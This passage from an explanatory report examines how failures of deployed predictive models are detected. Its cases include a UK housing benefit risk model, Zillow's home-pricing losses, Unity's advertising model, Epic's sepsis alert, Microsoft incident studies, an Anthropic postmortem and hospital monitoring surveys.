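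The measure of success is also flawed, because the department's guidance lets the council count a review as successful when a claimant loses the benefit for not answering its questions. Some of the 37% may therefore have had correct awards but failed to return a form. Test Valley Borough Council's page *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns claimants that the council will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month, though it adds that selection does not imply suspicion.

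Comparison with a random sample would settle some of this, but the Guardian's figures for housing benefit don't include one. For a different model, which checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the department compared flagged claims with a random sample and found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

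The department told the Guardian that it couldn't comment before the general election. The newspaper included two points in the department's favour. Every pound spent on full reviews in 2021–22 saved £2.71, and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had earlier held an inquiry at 11 councils and found no evidence that such tools harmed claimants.

The department could work out the success rate itself, because its circular required councils to record the outcome of every review so that it could extract the results. It may have known that the rate had fallen and decided that the savings justified the reviews. The scheme was still running in late 2025, when DWP's *LA Welfare Direct* (2025) advised councils on the move from the scheme's sixth year to its seventh. The public had only the pilot's 64% success rate until more than three years after the first year of use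 ended.

### How reporters get their evidence

Two of these cases relied heavily on records requests, which let a reporter or campaigner obtain outcome data that the operator would not have published. These requests apply only to public bodies, so they can't be used to get data from a private lender or a company that screens job applicants. Public bodies can also refuse a request or lack the records. The Markup asked 38 police departments for their patrol records, and only Plainfield's covered a long enough period to use. Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP officials fight to keep details of their models secret.

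The other half of the Plainfield evidence came from a security lapse. In January 2021 The Markup downloaded Geolitica's predictions for dozens of cities from an unprotected server, through a link on the Los Angeles Police Department's website. Access to the server was later restricted. Reporters can't rely on such lapses, and the available data limited the test to Plainfield, the only city with predictions, crime reports and patrol records. Plainfield isn't necessarily typical of Geolitica's customers.

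Complaints from people affected by a model can help a reporter decide where to look, but they rarely show how often the model is wrong. One housing benefit claimant recovered more than £19,000 after threatening a council with legal action, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit*. The *Independent* covered the case because the claimant's side suspected that the algorithm had played a part. Big Brother Watch started with data and then asked about individual cases. In *Research*, a thread on a forum for welfare advisers, its investigator reported already having data that suggested fewer changes than the pilot had promised, and asked advisers how the reviews were affecting their clients.

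Academic partners can supply what a newsroom lacks, as the MIT researchers did for STAT. Sometimes a reporter needs no outside help, as when *Nature* compared Google's flu estimates with the CDC's.

Reporters can also publish the material behind their findings. The MIT team released its code, and The Markup published its data and a long account of its method, so readers can recalculate the success rates. Publicity can bring political pressure too. After The Markup's *Prediction* series, a group of senators asked the US Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing.

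Story selection is the larger weakness, since a problem that the operator caught early is rarely news. An exception is Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, which describes how staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system found during a routine check that the performance of an algorithm for predicting cancer patients' risk of death had declined.

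Journalists also favour large, simple numbers. The Guardian's opening sentence included "more than 200,000 people", while the £2.71 saved per pound appeared much further down. In 2026, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* called Epic's first model "a technical flop", although one hospital comparison had found otherwise. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of the Guardian's article, relies heavily on press reports and so has the same bias.

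## Financial losses: Zillow's home buying and Unity's advertising model

Some companies lose money when their models make mistakes. If a company buys houses at prices a model recommends, the losses from the model's errors show up in its accounts, and publicly traded American companies must publish accounts every quarter. Investors can then learn of a failure without requesting records or seeing the model.

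### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow runs property websites and publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a house's current value. In 2018 it began buying houses to repair and resell, through a service called Zillow Offers. *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit, summarises the shareholders' account of how Zillow priced its offers. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, owners in some markets could get an initial offer without the pricing expert.

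In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{offer} = \text{forecast resale price} - \text{costs} - \text{margin}$$

Suppose the models forecast that a house will sell for $400,000 in a few months. Repairs, fees and interest will cost $36,000 and the company wants a $4,000 profit, so it offers $360,000. If the house sells for 3% less than forecast, at $388,000, the company loses $8,000 instead of making $4,000. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021. Over that many purchases, the same 3% error would turn an expected profit of $39 million into a loss of $77 million.

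This happens only if the errors run in the same direction. If forecasts were typically off by 10%, but were as often too high as too low, and each house's error was unrelated to the others, the errors would mostly cancel. The total for 9,680 houses would then typically be off by only about $4 million. The smaller 3% error costs $116 million because it applies to every house, as it might if a housing boom slowed across the country.

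Errors can also fail to cancel out because owners choose whether to sell. If a model overvalues 50 houses by 5% and undervalues another 50 by 5%, it is right on average. But if 16 owners with generous offers accept, and only four with low offers do, the company buys 20 houses that the model has overvalued by an average of 3%. MIT housing economist Bill Wheaton described a similar problem in *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Owners know their houses' faults, he said, and those who sell to such a company tend to have houses that are hard to sell. Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, said that about 90% of the people it made offers to went elsewhere. A company that checked its model against all house sales would miss this problem, which can occur without drift.

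### From the spring of 2021 to the closure

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow's forecasts seem to have been too low. Zillow aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on each house, but it made a profit of 5.76%. Jeremy Wacksman, then its chief operating officer, said in September that "a good chunk" of this came from rising house prices. On 15 June the company announced a new version of the Zestimate that reacted faster to market trends.

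The shareholders allege that Zillow also began a programme called Project Ketchup because it was missing its targets for buying houses. They say that from about the start of June until August it raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets, above the prices its algorithm and pricing analysts had indicated. They also allege that it tried to recover the money by paying contractors less for repairs, and that contractors began to refuse the work.

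Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter but sold only 3,032. On 18 October it stopped signing contracts to buy more until the end of the year. According to *Case Update* (2024), a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Hagens Berman, Zillow blamed a backlog of renovations and limits on its capacity. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, also gives a labour shortage as the company's reason. NPR instead reported that Zillow had cited the unpredictability of the housing market.

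The backlog was real, but it was also a reason to worry about the pricing. A house waiting for a builder has no resale price, so the backlog delayed any check of the summer's purchase prices against resale prices while the company kept buying.

On 2 November, two weeks after the pause, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought houses in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet bought. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days.

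Some outsiders noticed the overpayment shortly before the announcement. In the last week of October, Mike DelPrete, an independent property analyst, pointed out that Zillow was listing houses for less than it had paid, according to Inman, a property news site. Bank of America's analysts examined more than 300 of Zillow's listings, and Kahn reported their results the day after the announcement. Zillow had first listed the houses for an average of 5% more than it paid, then cut many of the asking prices by about 6%. At its latest prices it would lose 2% on the average house in the sample, and its houses in Austin, Texas, were listed at 7% less than it had paid. These analysts needed only each house's purchase price and asking price, which Zillow had before they did.

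### Did the model drift without anyone inside knowing?

If Zillow's model drifted, it is hard to believe that nobody inside the company knew. Barton told investors on 2 November that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible", so the company was measuring its errors. It had also changed the Zestimate in June to follow the market more quickly, and Wacksman knew that the profit on each house was far outside the target.

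The most detailed claims about what staff knew come from the shareholders' lawsuit, which relied on unnamed former employees. Zillow tried to discredit their statements, but the judge agreed to consider them because the complaint gave each person's job, responsibilities and dates of employment. According to these witnesses, Zillow was missing its purchase targets and "under-modeling" the rise in house prices, which means its forecasts were too low. If that's true, managers knew about this error and responded by paying more for houses, just before the forecasts became too high.

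It is less clear when they learned they were overpaying. In August 2021 Zillow told investors it had made progress in strengthening its pricing models. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), written for the US Supreme Court, maintains that this was true, and that the company decided the improvements weren't enough only after receiving more data. The shareholders claimed that executives had "internal misgivings" about the models' accuracy while doubling the number of purchases. Zillow's lawyers called their argument speculation.

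In the same brief, Zillow argues that outsiders already knew about the forecasting trouble, because analysts had reported it seven times before without any fall in the share price. Zillow had a legal reason to say so, since investors can't easily claim that a company hid something they had already read. The shareholders had a legal reason to argue that only insiders knew. Neither side's case depends on everyone at Zillow being unaware of the problem.

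It is unclear whether the model drifted, though the housing market certainly changed. According to Kahn, the number of houses sold at prices between $250,000 and $500,000 was growing by 48% a year in May 2021 but by only about 3% a few months later. A model trained on data from the boom could easily have forecast too much growth afterwards, and the June update may have made this worse by giving recent price rises more weight. But Barton said that Zillow had been unable to predict prices accurately enough to make the business safe, which suggests that the forecasts may never have been good enough.

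The third possibility is that managers, not the model, set the prices that lost money. Kahn reports that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% across the roughly 18,000 houses it owned or had agreed to buy, which is close to the size of the alleged increases. The accounts aren't enough to separate losses caused by the managers' increases from losses caused by the model.

| | Forecast correct | Forecast 4.5% too high | Forecast correct, managers add 5% |
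|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast resale price | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Price paid | $360,000 | $360,000 | $378,000 |
| Repairs, fees and interest | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Actual resale price | $400,000 | $382,000 | $400,000 |
| Profit or loss | +$4,000 | −$14,000 | −$14,000 |

Even the last column may be too simple. Zillow's lawyers described the increases as manual adjustments to keep up with rising prices. If the model's forecasts were 5% too low in May, adding 5% was a sensible correction, and the mistake was to keep adding it after price growth slowed. Monthly records of forecasts, offers and resale prices would show whether this is what happened, and Zillow presumably has them.

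Zillow agreed to settle the shareholders' lawsuit before a court decided who was right. The first shareholder sued in November 2021. In December 2022 the judge let most of the claims proceed, but at that stage a court has to assume the allegations are true. An appeals court let the shareholders continue suing as a group in 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, as KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports. Three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash, without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A judge still has to approve the agreement. Insurance should cover about $48 million, and Zillow Group (2026) recorded a charge of $165 million for the rest.

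The court had scheduled a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. If the judge approves the settlement, the former employees will not testify before a jury, and the public may never see the figures that would show whether the model drifted.

### Bad data at Unity

Unity Software makes software for building video games and runs a service that places advertisements in games. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to set a bid each time a game requests an advertisement, as the investor column *Story Stocks* explains. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), John Riccitiello, then its chief executive, told investors in May 2022 that a fault in Unity's platform had made the tool less accurate. He also said the company had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

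Unity didn't say what was wrong with the data, but an invented example shows how such a fault can do harm. Suppose 2% of players who see an advertisement install the advertised game, and each installation is worth $3 to the advertiser, so the advertisement is worth 6 cents each time it appears. If a customer's records count every installation twice, a model trained on them will estimate a rate of 4% and bid up to 12 cents. The software produces no error message, because 4% is a possible rate. The advertiser gets half the installations it expected for its money and may spend less next month.

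The players in the example behave as they did before and only the records are wrong, unlike in drift caused by a change in the world. Riccitiello described the market as "otherwise healthy" and the problem as self-inflicted. Input monitoring can in principle catch a fault like this. Unity said it was now "deploying monitoring, alerting and recovery systems", which suggests its earlier checks were missing or inadequate.

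Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, with roughly 60% (about $66 million) falling in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Unity (2022) later reported second-quarter revenue of $297 million, up 9% on the year before. With another $66 million, growth would have been about 33%, close to the 36% at the top of Unity's original range for the year, so the estimate looks reasonable.

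The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the model's errors, though, because Riccitiello included the effect of postponing new products while engineers repaired the damage. It also leaves out the first quarter, although he said growth in the affected division had slowed significantly in February and March.

Investors heard about the problem in May, two or three months after the slowdown began. Unity did not say how its staff found it. An engineer may have spotted the bad data, or falling revenue may have prompted someone to look for a cause.

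Each company's explanation also suited its plans. Zillow, which was closing its home-buying business, blamed a market too unpredictable for anyone to forecast safely, while Unity kept its advertising business and called the problem "temporary and not structural". Both explanations may be right, but investors had little to go on besides the companies' own statements.

### Losses depend on who pays

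Financial losses are clearer evidence than the other kinds because nobody has to choose a definition of the outcome, as researchers do with sepsis. A house either sells for more than it cost or it doesn't. Executives also pay attention to a loss of $304 million, whereas they may ignore a falling AUC.

But financial losses become visible late. According to the shareholders, Zillow began to overpay around June, and the public did not learn the size of the loss until November. Even then, most of the houses Zillow bought that summer had not sold, so the reported loss of $304 million was based on a new forecast of their prices.

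A loss is also weak evidence of model failure in a business that investors already expect to lose money. Zillow's home-buying division had lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020 and $118 million in the first half of 2021, partly because of the ordinary cost of expansion. Investors had no reason to suspect the pricing model until a loss was several times larger than usual.

The more serious limitation is that a loss appears only when the operator pays for the error. In the spring of 2021 Zillow's forecasts were apparently too low, and the company made more than it had planned on each house, at the expense of owners who might have got more elsewhere. Zillow noticed that it was buying too few houses, but an accountant looking only at the profit on each one would have thought the model was doing very well. A few months later, forecasts that were too high cost Zillow hundreds of millions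 of dollars, and it closed the home-buying business.

Unity's losses were less direct. If its tool bid badly, advertisers lost money first, and Unity lost revenue because they could measure their results and move their budgets elsewhere. If they had been unable to leave, the same fault might have cost Unity very little. Riccitiello expected revenue to recover as customers increased their spending again.

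Many people affected by predictive models have no such freedom. A hospital patient whose sepsis alert never sounds can't respond by cutting the software company's revenue. A lender that wrongly rejects a reliable borrower loses the interest it would have earned, but its accounts don't record the loss. In the British housing benefit scheme, the full reviews saved more than they cost, so a success rate far below the pilot's never appeared as a loss.

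## What operators' own records, surveys and interviews show

The best-known silent failures are a biased sample, because a fault that an operator finds and repairs in-house seldom becomes public. Suppose operators find 80 of 100 failures and publish accounts of four, while outsiders find the other 20 and publish accounts of 18. Someone who counted only the published cases would conclude that outsiders found 82% of the failures, when they found 20%.

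The size of the error depends on r, the number of times likelier a failure is to reach print if an outsider found it:

$$\frac{\text{all failures outsiders found}}{\text{all failures operators found}} = \frac{1}{r}\times\frac{\text{published failures outsiders found}}{\text{published failures operators found}}$$

In the example, outsiders published 90% of the failures they discovered and operators published 5%, so r, the ratio of the two rates, is 18. If outsiders found four out of every five published failures, they found most failures overall only if r is below 4. Nobody seems to have measured r, but it is probably higher than 4, because companies rarely write about faults their customers never saw.

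Engineers log faults whether or not anyone outside hears of them, so operators' internal records include failures that were never made public. Surveys and interviews can also uncover such failures. None of these sources includes failures that nobody has noticed.

### A hospital that switched off its alert

Some in-house discoveries become public. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alert when the pandemic changed its patients (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021). Nurses had reported that the alert was sounding too often, and the hospital paused it three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

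The researchers counted the model's alerts, at most one per patient per day, at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They lined up the weeks by the date of each system's first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks after the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | 10,001 to 10,364 | 863 to 983 | 9% to 10% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
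| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Cancelling planned surgery would by itself have raised the share of patients with an alert, but it explains only part of the rise. Three weeks before the first case, there were 953 alerts a day. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%, but the actual share was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

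Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the case does not show that the model drifted. The decision to pause the alert may have been right even if the model was no worse than before. Even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff, and many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, not a new virus.

The hospital's own staff noticed the problem and acted long before the public heard, which is evidence against the claim that outsiders notice first. But nurses reported the problem, so the case does not show that monitoring software works. A program that counted alerts might have been quicker, because the daily count across the 24 hospitals first rose above its earlier range in week 2 of the table, and Michigan paused the alert in week 3.

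The nurses noticed the excess alarms but not the cases the model missed. In 2018–19, before the pandemic, it had missed two thirds of Michigan's sepsis cases. Missed cases trigger no alarm, and it took a study of stored records to count them.

### Incident records at Microsoft

Large technology companies keep a record of each incident, meaning a fault that their engineers have to deal with. The record usually shows whether a monitor or a person raised it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's records to compare incidents in its generative AI services, which write text or produce images on request, with incidents in its other cloud services. The records run from June 2020 to February 2024 and include hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents.

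| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors raised | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

People reported nearly three times as large a share of incidents in the generative AI services as in the older ones. False alarms don't explain the gap, since without them people still reported 39% of incidents in the generative AI services and 14% in the older ones. Monitors gave false alarms more often than people did in the generative AI services, but slightly less often in the older ones.

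These figures are weaker evidence about silent failure than they look. The 38.3% attributed to people includes incidents found by Microsoft's engineers as well as by its customers. The generative AI services were also young, with 45.9% still in development or in preview, when customers can try a service before its full release. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Chen and colleagues counted about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors raised, against 74 in the other services, so detection relied on a relatively small set of checks. The gap may shrink as the services mature.

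Silent failures were also a minority of the incidents. In a separate sample of high-severity incidents, 49.8% involved slow or unavailable services and 35.7% involved failed deployments, both of which usually produce errors. The other 14.5% involved a service that ran normally but returned a bad result. Most of these were poor-quality answers, and the rest were faults in the filters that block harmful content.

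If this mix held for all incidents and people had reported every bad result, bad results would still make up only 38% of the incidents that people reported, so most of the reports must have concerned something else. The study reports that users often identify the bad results, but gives no figure.

One monitor that Chen's team describes raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. It can miss bad results because a fluent but wrong answer counts as a successful call. Checking the answer itself is harder than checking a sepsis prediction, because often no later event settles whether the answer was right, and a reader has to judge it.

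Engineers also resolved incidents faster when a monitor raised them than when a person did, often because the alert linked to a troubleshooting guide. A customer's complaint that the answers have got worse gives them much less information. Incidents raised by monitors went to the right team at the first attempt 90.7% of the time, partly because the alerts name the service at fault. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported.

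*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study by Microsoft engineers, examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and some other models. Automatic alerts caught 115 of them (74%) before any customer reported a problem. That share is higher than the earlier 61.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies counted different services, severities and kinds of discovery.

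All 156 incidents in the later study came with an error code, most often the one for a general server failure, yet in 41 of them something other than an alert revealed the problem first. The engineers attribute some late detection to services with little traffic, badly set alerts and missing measurements. About five incidents involved invalid output caused by a wrong setting. In one case the paper describes, a speech model under heavy load sometimes produced malformed output, which was discovered because other software could not read it. Output that was wrong but well formed would not have caused that error.

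### An agent system whose operator read the output

Records devoted to silent failures are rarer. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes 22 silent failures in one personal assistant that Wu built and uses. The assistant is an agent, a system built on large language models that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends Wu the results in chat messages.

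The incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. In each, the system was failing while every automatic check showed no problem. People discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading what the system had sent and thinking, for instance, that a summary looked shallow or that a message was missing. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

In one incident, a malformed character in a web page caused a request to fail. A logging fault saved the error messages as if they were the data the request should have returned. A language model, asked to find patterns in that data, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis that did not exist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. Each component ran as coded, so no check failed.

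Checks can fail silently too. Wu's system had 827 checks and 4,286 software tests, but 67 of the checks had been running no code for months and reporting a pass each time. Wu found this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught but didn't. In the 60-day failure, the computer's security settings stopped a backup from reaching an external disk and also blocked some of the diagnostic tools meant to find the cause. Those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal.

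Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. None of the checks would have been enough, although two incidents might have produced a partial early warning. This result was almost guaranteed, because the collection included only incidents that the checks had missed. This is also why the software tests found hardly any of the 22 incidents.

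In 12 of the 15 cases, no software check covered the kind of fault that occurred. In 13 of the 15, new checks written afterwards would block at least half of the failures in the same class. This evidence suggests that software checks are good at stopping a known fault from returning but poor at recognising a new one. A person reading a message can notice that it is odd without having anticipated the fault.

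The paper is a preprint about one system over eight weeks, and the person who judged the incidents also runs the system. Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu also warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator, and has since added an automated observer that reviews each day's messages. Faults in the surrounding software caused the failures described, so none of them is drift in the sense of a changing world. The case supports only the limited point that the operator noticed first, mostly by reading the output rather than through an alarm.

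### Users who noticed before the company did

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company learned that some of Claude's answers had become worse. Users began to complain in early August 2025, but the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

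The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Engineers began to roll out a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

The early complaints were hard to interpret because the fault was rare. Suppose users complain about 1% of ordinary answers and 5% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.03%. If 16% do, it rises to 1.64%, which someone watching the total would notice.

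The fault could be much more obvious to an affected user. Once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too, so one person could get a long run of poor answers while the average hardly changed. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

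The second fault could be noticed without statistics. From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or produced obvious errors in computer code. The company reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters. The third fault made some models occasionally drop the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it with a workaround in December 2024 and exposed it when they removed the workaround.

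The company had tested its models throughout, using standard question sets, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says these tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the answers people were complaining about. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

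This case supports the claim about outsiders, since the users neither built nor ran the models. The faults lay in the systems running the models, which had not changed themselves, so this wasn't drift. The case also illustrates the bias in published cases. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the problems. If its own tests had caught the first fault on 6 August, when it affected less than 1% of requests, the company would probably have fixed it without publishing a report.

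### What hospitals say about monitoring

Incident records come from organisations that have monitors, so researchers have to survey organisations to find out how many look for failures at all. In 2023 the American Hospital Association added questions about predictive models to its survey of US hospitals' information technology. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers from 2023 and 2024. The table covers hospitals that used predictive models.

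| What the hospital did | 2023, at least a few models | 2023, all or most | 2024, at least a few models | 2024, all or most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy on its own data | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 73% | 45% | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after introduction | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Other reports of the 2023 survey give lower figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated their accuracy locally and 44% evaluated them for bias. These figures almost match the shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2023, so they probably count only those hospitals and are not comparable with the 82% and 74% for 2024. When both years are counted the same way, accuracy testing rose by about eight percentage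 points and bias testing by about twelve. The share of hospitals that tested at least a few models hardly changed.

The figure for monitoring after introduction is the most relevant to silent failure, but there is no earlier year to compare it with. It is also a generous measure, because a hospital that had looked at its models once since installing them could give the same answer as one that compared predictions with outcomes every week. The survey has no question about whether monitoring ever found a problem, which would be a better test of who notices failures.

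The chief information officer typically fills in the form, and may know of a policy without knowing whether anyone follows it. In 2024, 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after introduction. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will find it hard to learn what data the developer trained it on.

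About half the hospitals answered in 2024. Those that didn't were more often small, rural and outside any larger health system, so Huang's team gave more weight to similar hospitals that did answer. The weighting corrects for differences in size and location, but not for the possibility that hospitals with poor oversight were less willing to reply.

Hospitals with fewer resources also monitored less. In 2024, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals and 47% of critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds. Fierce Healthcare reported that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used models from their health-record supplier, probably because building and testing take similar skills.

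The published evaluations of Epic's sepsis model came mostly from large academic health systems, whose patients may differ from those of a remote hospital. If the model fails at the remote hospital, there may be no one on site who can show it, and a good result from a large city hospital will not reveal the failure.

In 2024, 66% of hospitals said that a committee or task force for predictive models was responsible, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. About three quarters said that several groups were accountable, and only 3% said that none was.

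### Why people may not look

By contrast, the specialists whom Owens and colleagues interviewed recalled failures that had nearly all been discovered by chance or through improvised checks. The interviewee who described the faulty laboratory system had worked in the hospital's IT department, which had not noticed the fault until a researcher pointed it out.

The interviews help explain how a hospital could truthfully say in a survey that it monitors its models while its staff discover failures by accident. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so the hospital decided to check each model at least once a year. If a model broke suddenly on a random day, a yearly check would find the fault six months later on average, and up to a year later. Another specialist said his hospital started using a tool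 and later compared its overall results with the published ones, a check he called elementary.

One specialist's team regularly calculated drift and retrained a model when the results moved outside set limits. He said the predictions always drifted, with the seasons and even between Monday and Friday, so the team had to decide which changes mattered while treatment and hospital policy were also changing. Another specialist described testing a model separately for each group of patients, then called the whole procedure "pie in the sky". Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals that were building their own models.

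Nearly all of the participants talked about drift or faults in data and design, so ignorance of the problem doesn't explain this. The researchers suggest several other reasons.

One reason is competition. A clinical informaticist (a specialist in hospital data systems) said that colleagues know about the flaws but do not want to be "left behind". Money and recognition go to people who introduce new tools, and those who keep old models accurate get little of either. Maintenance also suffers when staff leave. Another informaticist said a university could afford only junior engineers, who left for better-paid jobs once they understood the models.

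Another reason is that the harm is hard to see. A legal scholar pointed out that hospital patients are already ill, so when one gets worse it's difficult to tell whether the model, the doctor or the disease was responsible. A hospital may therefore use a failing model for years without a single case that clearly needs explaining. Zillow, by contrast, eventually made a profit or a loss on each house.

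Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals can benefit from not knowing about a model's failures. They borrow the idea of strategic ignorance from the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who argues that institutions sometimes maintain ignorance because it protects them. A hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. If it monitors a model and finds that the model misses cases in one group of patients, it has to repair the model, withdraw it or explain why it kept using it.

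The interviews give less support to this last idea, that managers prefer not to know, than to the others. Participants described colleagues who knew that models in general degrade but gave priority to something else. That is different from suspecting that a particular model is failing and deciding not to check. Overwork and unclear responsibility, which several participants blamed, could produce the same neglect without anyone wanting to remain ignorant. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know what happened when someone at a hospital asked for money or staff to monitor a model, and who refused.

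The study is also small. Its 21 participants were recruited through personal contacts, academic websites and other participants' recommendations, and all of them did some academic research. They may have been more critical of their hospitals than the average chief information officer, while an officer filling in a survey may be more generous. People also remember a failure that surprised them better than one that a routine check caught, which would make chance discoveries seem more common than they are. But a participant had little reason to invent a hospital that checks its models once a year. A yearly check would count as monitoring in the survey, yet a nurse, a patient or an outside researcher would still have most of the year to notice a failure first.

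## Experiments on whether software monitors and human reviewers detect failing models

Unlike documented cases, experiments can include failures that nobody notices, because researchers either change the data themselves or study a period when they know a change occurred. They then record how often software or people respond.

### How a drift detector works

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference sample, usually from a period when the model was working well, so it can run without data on actual outcomes.

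Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patients have become older. It takes four earlier patients, aged 40, 45, 55 and 60, and four recent ones, aged 65, 70, 75 and 90. The averages are 50 and 75, a difference of 25 years. To see whether chance could explain this, the software pools the eight ages and splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only two splits give a difference of 25 years, the real one and the same one with the groups swapped. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, is 2/70, or 0.029. If the hospital has set the alarm threshold at 0.05, the software raises an alarm.

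Comparing averages isn't enough, though. If every earlier patient was 60, and half the recent ones are 40 and half are 80, the average age is the same. Many detectors therefore use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. It relies on a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

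Here x and x′ are cases from the reference sample, y and y′ are recent cases, and the bars mark averages over all pairs. In the example, the average similarity is 1 among the earlier patients, 0.5 among the recent ones and about 0 between the two groups, so the squared MMD is about 1.5. It would be 0 for two identical groups. The software then reshuffles the cases, as before, to calculate a p-value.

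The alarm level also sets the rate of false alarms. A hospital that runs one test a week at 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

### Tests on X-rays

An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so monitoring software has to summarise it first. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to turn each image into 512 numbers. They combined these with the outputs of the model they were monitoring, which looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Their data were 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada.

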